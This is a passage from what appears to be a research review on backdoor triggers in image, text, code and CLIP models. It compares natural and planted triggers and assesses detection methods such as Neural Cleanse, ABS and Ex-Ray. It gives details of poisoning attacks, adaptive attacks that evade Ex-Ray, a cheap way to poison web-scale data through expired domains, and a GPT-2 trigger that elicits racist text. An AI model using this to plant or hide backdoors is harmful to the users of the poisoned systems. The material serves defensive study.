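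The table gives the success rates on six networks trained to recognise two or five kinds of ImageNet photographs. The hidden-trigger and clean-label attacks are stealthier poisoning methods in which the poisoned images keep plausible labels. The last column shows the rates for patches cut at random from the same adversarial examples.

| Poisoning method | Labels | Planted trigger | Alternative trigger | Random patch |
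|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 20.39% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 11.02% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 14.93% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 14.32% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 8.23% |
| Clean label | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 18.02% |

The alternative trigger worked better than the planted one on all six networks. Sun and colleagues also tried the method on 20 poisoned networks from each of four TrojAI datasets, excluding networks with photo-filter triggers. The average success rate fell from 98.76% on the simplest dataset to 82.20% on the most complex.

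The researchers worried that their own experience might have helped them choose good patches, so they recruited 15 people who knew some machine learning but were unfamiliar with backdoors. Five of these people used the full method on 50 TrojAI networks and correctly identified 89% as clean or poisoned. Their patches worked 97% of the time on poisoned networks and 6% of the time on clean ones.

This comparison is good evidence that poisoning made the networks respond to a wider range of patterns, because the same people used the same tool on both kinds of network. It doesn't show that the clean networks had no triggers, because optimising every pixel is a stronger search than choosing patches by eye and might have found triggers that the participants missed.

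The networks in the table may also have been especially easy to fool. For the BadNets and hidden-trigger attacks, the researchers retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network on the poisoned images, so the network had to recognise the trigger using features it had already learned, such as colours. That could explain why a patch of a similar colour worked so well.

### Whether alternative triggers survive a repair

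Finding and disabling one trigger may leave others working. Wang and colleagues switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer of one of the face-recognition networks, starting with those that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger. That trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network on images that carried the recovered trigger but had correct labels was much more effective, reducing the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

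Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that the problem is general and that a backdoor can remain usable after a defender disables the planted trigger. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images in three collections of colour photographs and used two standard network designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Their four triggers were a white three-by-three square, a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the image, a slight warping of the image, and a pattern computed separately for each image.

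Their search uses the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final layer. They average the features over clean images and again over images with the planted trigger. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a "backdoor direction" d. For each image, the search then looks for a changed version x that maximises

J(x) = −CE(f(x), t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩.

CE is the cross-entropy for the target label t, so the first term rewards a confident prediction of that label. The second term, weighted by β, rewards features φ(x) that point along d. In the main experiment, each pixel value could change by at most 32/255, about an eighth of its range.

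At 10% poisoning, the search reached the target label for 63.44% to 100% of images across the 24 combinations of data, network and trigger. In 19 of the 24, the search had a higher success rate than the planted trigger.

Abad and colleagues then used two existing defences to repair ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean network. The table shows the success rates after the repairs. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so guessing at random would give 10%.

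| Planted trigger | Planted, after BAN | New changes, after BAN | Planted, after NAD | New changes, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Warping | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended picture | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Separate pattern per image | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues compute a new change for every image, so these changes are adversarial examples, not triggers in the sense of one fixed pattern. Clean networks have adversarial examples too, so the high figures after repair might reflect this ordinary weakness of neural networks and have little to do with the backdoor. Running the same search on clean networks would help test this, but Abad and colleagues report testing those networks only with the planted triggers, which succeeded about as often as chance.

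Abad and colleagues argue that the direction d rules this out, because it leads the search through the backdoor. But on the CIFAR-10 network with the white square, an ordinary targeted attack that ignored d did as well, reaching 99.89% compared with 99.78% for the search that used d. Moving an image's features along d does make the target label more likely, but a clean network also has such a direction for every label. They acknowledge that the strongest evidence would be a single change that works across many images and networks, and leave the search for one to future work.

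Popovic and colleagues had already found something similar in networks poisoned with LIRA, an attack that generates a different faint noise pattern for each image. They searched for one fixed noise pattern that worked on all images. The average smoothed success rate was 75.0% on CIFAR-10, 93.4% on traffic signs and 98.6% on digits. On clean networks, the same search reached only 15.8%, 10.2% and 16.0%. Here the poisoning clearly created fixed triggers that the attacker had never used.

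### How far the laboratory evidence reaches

Tanh_3_10 has only 30 hidden neurons, but it shows that a network can contain working triggers even if nobody has tampered with it. If a search had found the same two triggers in a downloaded network, an investigator could reasonably have suspected the supplier of tampering.

A single example can't show how common such triggers are. The full procedure found triggers for two of the 60 network-label pairs it covered, but many runs were inconclusive, so the true number could be higher. Pham and Sun also chose the six networks to vary in size and activation function, rather than sampling at random from the networks people use. A rate for three-by-three patches on handwritten digits wouldn't apply to large networks trained on photographs.

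A known training history is more useful for comparisons, since researchers can run the same search with the same limits on poisoned and clean networks. In the LIRA experiment, a score of 75% on poisoned networks would be hard to interpret without the 15.8% on clean ones. The comparison still depends on the triggers the researchers chose to plant, and a real attacker may choose one that the search handles badly.

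## Scans of public pre-trained models

Tanh_3_10 has 30 hidden neurons and no practical use. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 networks that people download and use. Forty of them classify images, 14 classify text and two analyse compiled programs. The researchers report 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every network.

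Twenty of the image classifiers were trained on ImageNet and came from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used software library. The other 20 were trained on CIFAR-10 and came from two collections on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Tao and colleagues drew the first group at random from 36 candidates and the second from 32, so the results are evidence about the whole collections. If four of the 36 ImageNet networks had no trigger that the search could find, a random sample of 20 would have missed all four only about 3% of the time.

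### A definition that ignores the attacker

The definition covers planted and natural triggers alike. A network f is vulnerable if there is a transformation g, the trigger, that meets these conditions:

- f is accurate on ordinary inputs;
- f gives the transformed input g(x) the target label;
- the same g works on most of the inputs it is meant for;
- a person would give g(x) the same label as x.

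Tao and colleagues combine the second and third conditions by requiring the average cross-entropy for the target label to stay below a small number τ. This limits the share of inputs that can fail. If an input doesn't receive the target label, the network assigns that label a probability of at most one half, so the input's cross-entropy is at least 0.693. With τ = 0.1, for example, at most 0.1/0.693, or about 14%, of the inputs can fail.

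The last condition needs a person to look at every image, which no optimiser can do. Tao and colleagues therefore replace it with a distance:

Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β.

Here h converts an image into a representation, Φ measures the distance between two representations, and β is the limit on that distance. For a patch, h leaves the image unchanged and Φ counts the changed pixels. That count is useless for a photo filter, which changes nearly every pixel but leaves the subject recognizable. For filters, h is a separate neural network that turns the image into features such as colour and texture, and Φ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of features.

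A small distance doesn't guarantee that a person would judge the image the same way, because a few pixels in the right place can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. Tao and colleagues report no test in which people labelled the transformed images, so the fourth condition depends entirely on the choice of h, Φ and β.

### The search and the counting rule

The search looks for the g that minimises the average over the images of

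ℓ(f(g(x)), t) + λ·k·[Φ(h(g(x)), h(x))/β]^b.

The first term is the cross-entropy for the target label t. The second is a penalty on distance, where λ and k are positive weights and b is greater than 1. For example, with k = 1 and b = 10, the bracket contributes 0.001 at half the permitted distance, 1 at the limit and 6.2 at 20% over it. The penalty therefore stays small over most of the permitted distance but rises steeply beyond the limit.

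The transformation g takes one of two forms. One is the mask and pattern from Neural Cleanse, except that both can depend on the image. The other converts the image into features, changes them with a small adjustable layer and converts the result back into pixels. Tao and colleagues use these two forms to imitate 11 kinds of planted image trigger from earlier research.

A trigger that adapts to each image is a weaker finding than a fixed patch, because the more freely g can respond to the image, the closer it comes to computing a separate adversarial example for each one. Adaptive triggers also take more data to fit. Most searches used 300 images for ImageNet or 100 for CIFAR-10, but searches for two kinds of adaptive trigger used 2,000 or 5,000.

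Tao and colleagues count a trigger as valid if it is no larger than the planted trigger it imitates. They give no minimum success rate for the 315 triggers.

### Results on image classifiers

In VGG16, one of the PyTorch networks, a patch of about 22×22 pixels (0.9% of the image) caused 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to get the same label. This natural trigger required no tampering with the training data. It is a fifth of the size of a planted patch, covering 4.6% of the image, that Tao and colleagues show in a poisoned ImageNet network.

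The next table gives the 20 CIFAR-10 networks' results for triggers meant to work on images of any label. For each network and type, Tao and colleagues report the highest success rate among the target labels they tried.

| Type of trigger | What the limit restricts | Average success rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Number of pixels | 88.31% | 75.89–95.54% |
| Patch that varies with the image | Number of pixels | 83.58% | 59.10–97.96% |
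| Pixels whose shape and place vary with the image | Number of pixels | 57.73% | 37.46–82.08% |
| Composite (half of another picture) | Number of pixels | 99.95% | 99.86–100.00% |
| Warping | Total change in pixel values | 31.50% | 18.90–46.38% |
| Faint noise that varies with the image | Total change in pixel values | 95.53% | 73.45–99.60% |
| Blended pattern | Largest change to a pixel | 86.39% | 61.34–99.91% |
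| Simulated reflection | Largest change to a pixel | 79.72% | 60.47–91.89% |
| Faint stripes | Largest change to a pixel | 68.65% | 39.32–86.31% |
| Photo filter | Change in features | 67.99% | 29.51–94.41% |
| Artistic style | Change in features | 89.78% | 74.12–98.08% |

These rates may be slightly too high by the stricter definition of success rate, because Tao and colleagues measure them over the whole test set, and a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images already belong to the target class. If all of those images were counted as successes, excluding them lowers the average for patches from 88.31% to about 87% and the average for warping from 31.50% to about 24%.

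The search clearly failed for warping triggers. Tao and colleagues conclude that clean networks have no natural triggers of this kind, and suggest that the real world contains no such twisted lines for a network to learn from. A failed search can't prove that these triggers don't exist, but the search did much better on the other types. The search for a change in features that would work on images of every label also found nothing in some ImageNet networks.

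To see whether other trigger types were possible beyond the 11, Tao and colleagues tried one that no attacker had used. They split each image into its frequencies, from broad gradations of light to fine detail, overwrote some of them with a fixed pattern, and converted the result back into pixels. The altered images look as though raindrops had fallen on them. The trigger worked on an average of 89.40% of images across the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. Anyone checking the networks only for known trigger types would have missed it.

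### Whether half a picture is a trigger

The composites have the highest success rates in the table. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the version of the study published in 2024, Tao, Cheng and colleagues report that this trigger replaces 50% of the image, compared with 6% for the patch. They call its near-perfect success rate unsurprising, since half an image from another class will very likely change the label.

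This doesn't seem to meet the fourth condition. Someone shown the left half of an aeroplane next to the right half of a car would probably name both. If the target label is "aeroplane", the network's output is defensible because the picture is ambiguous. Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

The original composite attack was more troubling. In its example, a network outputs "cat" when an aeroplane appears in a picture of a car, although the picture contains no cat. A pasted object is persuasive evidence of a trigger when the target label describes neither the object nor the scene. The size limit can't capture this distinction because it counts pixels regardless of what they depict. The planted composites cover half the image, so the limit also allows natural composites that cover half.

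### What the total of 315 depends on

The table has 220 entries, one for each combination of network and trigger type. The success rate is at least 50% in 185 of them, at least 80% in 118, and at least 90% in 84. Excluding composites lowers these counts to 165, 98 and 64. The number of triggers found therefore ranges from 64 to 185, depending on the success threshold and whether composites count.

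The total also depends on how many labels were tried. Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target labels per network for triggers meant to work on every image, and three to five random pairs for triggers that turn one label into another. Five or six labels are about half of the possible targets in CIFAR-10, which has ten labels. ImageNet has 1,000, so a longer search could presumably have raised the total a great deal. A success rate for a fixed trigger size, trigger type and set of labels is therefore more informative than the total.

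It's also unclear which networks the 315 triggers come from. The 2022 version covers 56 networks and states that each has at least one trigger. The 2024 version leaves out the two networks that analyse programs, but the total is still 315. The most likely explanation is that the count never included triggers from those two. It may include only image triggers, since Tao and colleagues describe the 315 as covering all four of their classes of image trigger.

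They contrast their 315 with what older scanners found in the same networks: 24 for Neural Cleanse, 53 for a method called ABS, and 65 for the mask-free search that Tao had developed with other colleagues. The older scanners look only for patches, so the comparison shows that a search over many kinds of trigger finds more than a search over one kind. It doesn't show how much better the new search is at finding patches, because that would require knowing how many of the 315 are patches.

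The 24 triggers from Neural Cleanse are in some ways the more worrying result. Many people have used that method to check downloaded networks, and it found convincing triggers in networks that were supposed to be clean.

Other searches would have missed these natural triggers. Tao and colleagues also applied Sun, Agarwal and Kolter's method, in which a person cuts patches out of smoothed adversarial examples, to a clean ImageNet network, and the resulting triggers worked only about 2% of the time. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter had taken similar failures as a sign that clean classifiers aren't broken in the way poisoned ones are. But an optimiser working directly on the pixels found natural triggers in similar networks, so part of the apparent difference between clean and poisoned classifiers came from the weaker search.

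### Networks trained to resist adversarial examples

Tao and colleagues also searched five ImageNet networks that had been trained on adversarial examples. All five use the ResNet-50 design, but they differ in ε, the largest adversarial change allowed to an image during training. A larger ε makes the network more resistant to adversarial examples but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

For small values of ε, the search kept finding valid patches with success rates above 70%. At ε = 5.0, the patch it found was much larger than the size limit, so it didn't count. That network passes because of where Tao and colleagues set the limit, not because it is free of triggers. It also labels only 56.13% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 75.80% for a normally trained network.

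Triggers that change an image's features gave a less regular result. At ε = 1.0, the success rate fell to 20.00%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about five points, to 70.43%. At ε = 3.0, the search found a valid trigger that worked 60.00% of the time. Either the more robust ε = 3.0 network was easier to attack in this way, or the search got stuck on the ε = 1.0 network. With only one network at each value of ε, there's no way to tell which.

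Pham and Sun had hoped that this kind of training might protect against triggers, but their experiment couldn't show whether it does. Results from these five networks suggest that it helps somewhat but considerably reduces accuracy, and that it protects slightly better against changes in features than against patches.

### "Tomatoes" and other words

The 14 text classifiers came from a popular public collection. Ten classify film reviews as positive or negative, and four sort news stories into four topics. Tao and colleagues used two existing search methods that optimise blends of words, and found a trigger of at most ten words for every classifier, with a success rate above 80%.

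Tao and colleagues report that the single word "tomatoes" made one film-review classifier label positive reviews as negative. It flipped 90% of the test samples, both in the 25,000 reviews from IMDB and in 1,066 from Rotten Tomatoes. They don't explain why, but reviewers who mention Rotten Tomatoes may often be complaining about a film that scored badly there. Nobody seems to have checked this.

Another of their examples, "compelling refreshing refreshing", makes the classifier label negative reviews as positive. A reader would still recognise the reviews as negative with those words added, so the trigger satisfies the definition. But the words are praise, and a classifier that counts praise would be expected to react to them. Li and colleagues added their penalty to keep such words out of the results. "Tomatoes" is better evidence because it expresses no opinion.

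The two program-analysis networks also had triggers, which consisted of five machine instructions and worked more than 80% of the time. *PELICAN*, by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, studies program-analysis networks more fully and attributes such triggers to defects in the training data or process.

### Triggers that exposed a shortcut

Three years earlier, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found triggers in ordinary language models and worked out where some came from. They started by putting a meaningless sequence such as "the the the" in front of every input. They then used the gradient to pick promising replacements for each word, tried them on a batch of examples, and kept the sequences with the lowest loss.

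On film reviews, the search excluded words that express an opinion. It returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with one word and to 13% with ten. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that longer triggers are nonsensical because the search changes each word separately.

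Their clearest results come from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one classifier classify 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

"Nobody" changes the meaning, so "contradiction" may be a sensible answer. That does not explain the effect of "championship", which cut the same classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to 0.06%.

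To find the cause, Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in the training data, for each label, by how much more often it occurred with that label than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. The words the search had found were generally near the top of these lists. The classifiers had learned to look for telltale words in the second sentence instead of comparing the two sentences.

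They then took words from the top of the list for contradiction and used them as triggers without any search. With "no", "tv" and "naked", accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77% respectively. Anyone with the training data could have found these triggers by counting words. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the ranking alone, because they used the data to predict new triggers and those triggers worked.

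The shortcut also explains why the triggers worked on a classifier that Wallace and colleagues hadn't used in the search. That classifier represented words differently but had learned from the same sentences. The trigger "nobody" reduced its accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%.

No trigger word was very effective at changing the other answers to entailment, and accuracy on contradiction pairs fell by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers choose entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed word can't exploit this shortcut because it can't increase the overlap in every pair. The form of a shortcut can therefore explain why a clean network might have excellent triggers for one label and none for another.

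Word counts explained less of the triggers' success in a second task, where a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. With a trigger sequence containing "new york" in front of the paragraph, the model answered "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. Replacing only those words in the trigger with "los angeles" raised the rate to 49.2%. Triggers that Wallace and colleagues built from the most informative words in the training data did little better than the answer alone. But when they cut each question down to "who", "when" or "where", the triggers worked every time. The model apparently picked any phrase of the right type in the right surroundings and mostly ignored the rest of the question.

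They also attacked GPT-2, OpenAI's public language model. A nonsensical sequence of six tokens made the 117-million-parameter version produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same sequence worked 58% of the time on a version three times the size.

Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) later adapted this search in *TIJO* to recover planted triggers from models that answer questions about images. They expect the optimisation to succeed only if the model has a backdoor, but Wallace and colleagues' results show why that expectation can't be relied on for text.

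### Code models and captioned pictures

More recent work extends the search to language models for programming. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined six of them, from the fairly small CodeBERT to GPT-3.5, on tasks such as finding defects and repairing code. It tested 44 combinations of model, task and target, and reports that natural triggers are common, even in the large models, but weaker than planted ones.

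In this setting, a trigger can be an ordinary variable or function name, which a programmer might type by accident. A defect detector that overlooks bugs near a common variable name could therefore fail without any attacker. Pixel patches hardly pose this risk, because an optimised 22×22 patch is very unlikely to appear in a photograph by chance.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, came across a natural trigger by searching the training data first. They studied CLIP, which trains a model to match pictures with their captions. The model can then classify a photograph by choosing the best-fitting caption from a list.

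Poisoned pictures in a CLIP model's training data end up in unusually sparse regions of the model's internal representation. Huang and colleagues scored how isolated each picture is by comparing the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for its neighbours. They then applied this test to CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures not known to be poisoned, and found what they call an unintentional backdoor. A popular public model from OpenCLIP, a project that trains and releases CLIP models, had learned the same backdoor from these data.

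This is a single trigger, compared with hundreds in Tao and colleagues' scan, but its origin is far better documented. Huang and colleagues could identify the training images from which the model learned it.

### Training histories taken on trust

Tao and colleagues describe their networks as normally trained, and in the 2024 version they add that the networks came from "trusted sources". For the networks from GitHub, the evidence of trustworthiness is the collection's star count, which was more than 100 for the CIFAR-10 networks and more than 2,000 for the text classifiers. Stars measure popularity, but they don't show what data a network was trained on or who handled its weights.

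Tampering is still an unlikely explanation for the overall result. Someone would have had to poison every network in the sample, across 15 design families and several unrelated publishers, and plant many kinds of trigger in each. Triggers can also appear without poisoning, as they did in Tanh_3_10, whose training data were known. Tao and colleagues retrained one CIFAR-10 network from scratch, and triggers from the downloaded networks still worked on it for roughly half of the images or more.

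How much a public model can be trusted also depends on what kind of model it is. Huang and colleagues note that poisoning an ordinary classifier usually takes 1–10% of the training images, which would be hard to hide in a collection as closely studied as CIFAR-10. For a CLIP model, 0.01% is enough. They cite research showing that an attacker could control that share of a web-scale collection for $10 by buying expired web addresses that the collection still links to. The backdoor in CC3M is called "unintentional" only because nobody has found a culprit or a motive.

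These arguments apply to the networks as a group and can't show that any particular one is clean. If a publisher had planted a small patch in one of the 40 image classifiers, the search could have found it, and Tao and colleagues would have counted it as natural.

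## Why clean networks have triggers, and how to tell them from planted ones

Someone who finds a trigger in a downloaded network needs to know what natural triggers look like before deciding whether anyone planted it. Most research on the cause of natural triggers attributes them to the training data, although the network's design and training method also matter.

### Features that come from the training data

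Some natural triggers make sense to a person. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows a 25×25-pixel patch that makes a clean ImageNet network label 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos, another small bird. The enlarged patch shows a junco's eyes and beak. The paper also describes a clean network from TrojAI's second round that classifies artificial traffic signs. Two of the signs are blue octagons that differ only in the small symbol at the centre, and the trigger that makes the network label the first sign as the second looks like the second sign's symbol. Liu and colleagues consider natural triggers inevitable when two classes are this similar, because a small patch can contain the whole difference between them.

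Some patches work on images of every label, so similarity between classes can't explain them. Tao and colleagues suspect that these patches exploit simple, low-level features that happen to correlate with one label in the training data. If so, different networks trained on the same data should learn the same features, and a trigger made for some of them should work on the others.

They tested this on eight public CIFAR-10 networks. Using 100 images, they searched for triggers that worked at once on three networks with different designs, then tried them on the other five. They made two patches and two changes to an image's features. One trigger of each type was meant for images of every label and the other only for dogs, and the target label was always "cat". Most success rates on the other five networks were above 70%. The feature change for images of every label did worst, but still worked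 on about half the test images in the three networks where it was weakest.

This shows that networks trained on the same data can share triggers, but it is weaker evidence that the data cause them. The search favoured shared triggers, because each had to work on three networks at once. All eight networks also came from one GitHub collection, so their training was probably similar. Most importantly, the experiment included no network trained on other data. If the same triggers also worked on a network trained on different photographs of the same ten kinds of object, the cause would have to be more general than the peculiarities of CIFAR-10. Wallace and colleagues' study of sentence pairs is better evidence that the data cause triggers, because they used the data to predict them.

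### Network design and training settings

Tao and colleagues also made triggers using two networks from the same design family. Triggers made on VGG networks worked well on other VGG networks but much less well on other designs, except for the patch for a single pair of labels, which worked across families. Triggers made on DenseNet networks behaved similarly.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than the design, since triggers made on a varied set of networks work on many others. But their results also show that many natural triggers depend on the design too. The success rates above 70% came from a search that had excluded triggers specific to one design.

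They retrained a ResNet-18 network from scratch, changing one training setting at a time, and applied the triggers from the first experiment. The original network updated its weights after every 256 images. Updating after every 64 or 128 images lowered the triggers' success rates by around 20 percentage points. A different optimiser weakened the patch meant for every label, and different learning-rate schedules weakened the corresponding feature change. Training for longer or shorter, or at a different learning rate, made little difference.

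These tests measure only whether old triggers survive retraining. A retrained network might resist those and still have new ones, and Tao and colleagues don't report searching the retrained networks again.

### Universal perturbations as an explanation

Pham and Sun suggested that universal adversarial perturbations caused the two triggers in Tanh_3_10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed these perturbations to the shape of the boundaries between labels. For many images, the shortest way across the nearest boundary runs in a similar direction, so one small change can push many of them across. The linear classifier with the four-pixel patch is the extreme case, because its boundary runs in the same direction everywhere.

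This explains how one pattern can work on many images, but not why the directions are so similar. The reason could be features that the training images share, so the two explanations are compatible. Universal perturbations also resemble natural triggers in that they often work on networks with other designs (Wang and Zhao, 2025, *BackWeak*).

Tao and colleagues distinguish triggers in clean networks from universal perturbations, because universal perturbations don't include photo filters, warping or half of another picture. But this is a difference in definition, so patches and universal perturbations could still have the same cause.

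### Does adversarial training help?

If natural triggers exploit the same weakness as adversarial examples, training a network to resist adversarial examples should remove some of these triggers. The evidence from TrojAI appears to conflict.

In TrojAI's second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean networks supplied to the teams had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. According to Liu and colleagues, IARPA responded by introducing adversarial training in the third round. Liu and colleagues compared the two rounds across a range of trigger sizes using ABS, a scanner that uses the behaviour of individual neurons to guess likely target labels before it searches for a trigger. ABS raised false alarms less often in the third round, but still raised them often when it could use large triggers.

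The improvement disappears if the patch size limit also changes. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues allowed patches of up to 900 pixels in the second round and 1,600 in the third. With these limits, ABS raised false alarms on 39% of clean networks in the second round and 41% in the third.

Reese and colleagues report a different analysis, in which the evaluators picked out the clean networks in each round that at least half of the teams' best detectors had called poisoned. They compared the training settings of these networks with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In the fourth round, the strength of adversarial training was the only setting that stood out, and the misjudged networks most often had the highest strength. The fifth round showed a similar tendency. The evaluators caution that the pattern didn't appear in every round and that the detectors correctly judged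 many networks with strong adversarial training. They haven't shown that adversarial training causes the mistakes.

The two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues count the networks in which one scanner finds a trigger below a size limit, while the evaluators count the networks that several detectors misjudge, and some of those detectors examine only the weights. Liu and colleagues describe the second round as full of natural triggers, yet by the evaluators' count the detectors widely misjudged only 2 of its 72 clean test networks. Different detectors may have raised false alarms on different networks, which would keep that count low. The evaluators also excluded detectors with poor scores, and the better ones may already ignore natural triggers.

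So both findings could be right. Adversarial training might make natural triggers larger, as it did in the most strongly trained ImageNet network that Tao and colleagues searched, and also make clean and poisoned networks harder to tell apart. A fairer test would be to train pairs of networks that differ only in adversarial training and search both with the same limit on trigger size.

The evaluators' analysis also gives some support to the data explanation. In the fifth round, half of the misjudged clean networks had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 text collections. The sixth and ninth rounds also had an over-represented collection. Natural triggers may be more common in networks trained on certain data, but the evaluators point out that the detectors might instead handle unusual data badly.

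### Judging a trigger by its size

Any test of whether a trigger was planted needs an assumption, as Khaddaj and colleagues argued. Neural Cleanse assumes that planted triggers are unusually small, but a planted trigger can be large, and a clean network can also have small triggers.

A size limit cannot separate natural triggers from planted ones where their sizes overlap. In the second TrojAI round, the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner that searches only for small triggers misses the largest. When Liu and colleagues let ABS use patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean networks. Natural triggers can also be very small, like the patch in VGG16.

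### Comparing a trigger with the target class

Liu and colleagues propose Ex-Ray, a method that examines how the network represents the trigger internally. They assume that a natural trigger adds features of the target class, as the junco's beak does, whereas a planted trigger works through features unrelated to what normally distinguishes the two classes.

Suppose a scanner has found a trigger that turns images of class V into class T. Ex-Ray splits the network at one of its later layers. The first part, g, turns an image into a set of features, and the second part, h, turns the features into a label. Ex-Ray then looks for a mask M, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, such that exchanging the masked features between an image x_v of class V and an image x_t of class T also exchanges their labels:

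h(M·g(x_v) + (1 − M)·g(x_t)) = V,

h((1 − M)·g(x_v) + M·g(x_t)) = T.

The first equation replaces the masked features of x_t with those of x_v, and the second does the reverse. An optimiser starts with every value of M at 1, which exchanges all the features, and reduces the values as far as it can while both equations hold. To save time, it pairs the images at random instead of trying every combination.

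The full test has these steps:

1. Find a mask M₁ for ordinary images of V and T.
2. Find a mask M₂ for images of V without the trigger and the same images with it.
3. Take the smaller value in M₁ and M₂ for each feature, and add these up. Call the trigger natural if the total is more than a share β of the smaller mask's sum.
4. If the overlap is too small, use each mask for the other's task. Call the trigger natural if both masks still exchange the labels for more than 80% of the images.

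For example, a made-up network might have five features and M₁ = (1, 0.6, 0, 0, 1). A trigger with M₂ = (1, 0.5, 0, 0.2, 0.8) overlaps with M₁ by 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. The masks sum to 2.6 and 2.5, so the overlap is 92% of the smaller sum and the trigger looks natural. A trigger with M₂ = (0, 0.3, 1, 0.9, 0) overlaps by only 0.3 out of 2.2, or 14%, so it looks planted unless it passes the last step.

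The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can hide features of V instead of adding features of T. Versions of Ex-Ray that checked only one direction were less accurate in all three TrojAI rounds tested.

The table shows results for ABS with and without Ex-Ray on networks with planted polygons. The last column shows the accuracy of calling every network clean, a useful comparison because clean networks outnumber poisoned ones.

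| TrojAI round | Poisoned networks flagged, before → after | Clean networks flagged, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy of always answering "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71.0% → 88.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70.2% → 87.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44.2% → 85.9% | 77.9% |

Liu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 17 to 41 percentage points, counting photo-filter triggers and a small test on ImageNet networks. The largest gain is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from the fourth round, where ABS alone did much worse than calling every network clean would have. They had set generous size limits so that ABS would miss few planted triggers and Ex-Ray would have many natural ones to remove.

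Ex-Ray also helped on test networks whose histories only the organisers knew. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.736 to 0.892 in the second round and from 0.549 to 0.902 in the fourth. With Neural Cleanse as the scanner, Ex-Ray reduced false alarms on second-round networks from 332 to 73, but it also reduced the number of poisoned networks found from 180 to 127.

Two of Ex-Ray's mistakes show the limits of its assumption. In one clean network, two signs were so similar that almost any small disturbance made the network mistake one for the other. The trigger the scanner found had none of the features that normally separate the signs, so Ex-Ray classified it as planted. In a poisoned network, the two signs differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white, and the attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural.

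An attacker could choose such a trigger on purpose. Liu and colleagues also trained a network so that images with the trigger looked like the target class internally. Their test still detected the poisoned network, but at the strongest attack setting that left the network usable, it also flagged 65% of 20 clean networks, presumably because it needed a much looser threshold. At that setting, the poisoned network's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 82%, compared with 89% at the weakest setting.

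A more basic problem is that many natural triggers may not resemble the target class. If Tao and colleagues are right about low-level features, a patch can exploit a quirk of the training data without looking like a cat. Ex-Ray could then mistake a natural trigger for a planted one.

### Comparing a network with clean ones

Another way to investigate a network's history is to compare it with networks known to be clean. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does this for small language models fine-tuned (trained further) from a public base model. It subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

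These raw scores are nearly useless because they mostly reflect the base model. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore computes the same scores for pairs of clean models and measures how many standard deviations each of the suspect's scores is above the clean average. It flags the suspect if the suspect's highest score exceeds the highest score from clean models held back for this purpose.

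The comparison works only if the clean models were trained similarly to the model being tested. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, so the test wrongly flagged them. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still flagged every backdoored model in that experiment. But learning rate is only one of many training settings that can vary, and the corrected test was tried on only six clean models.

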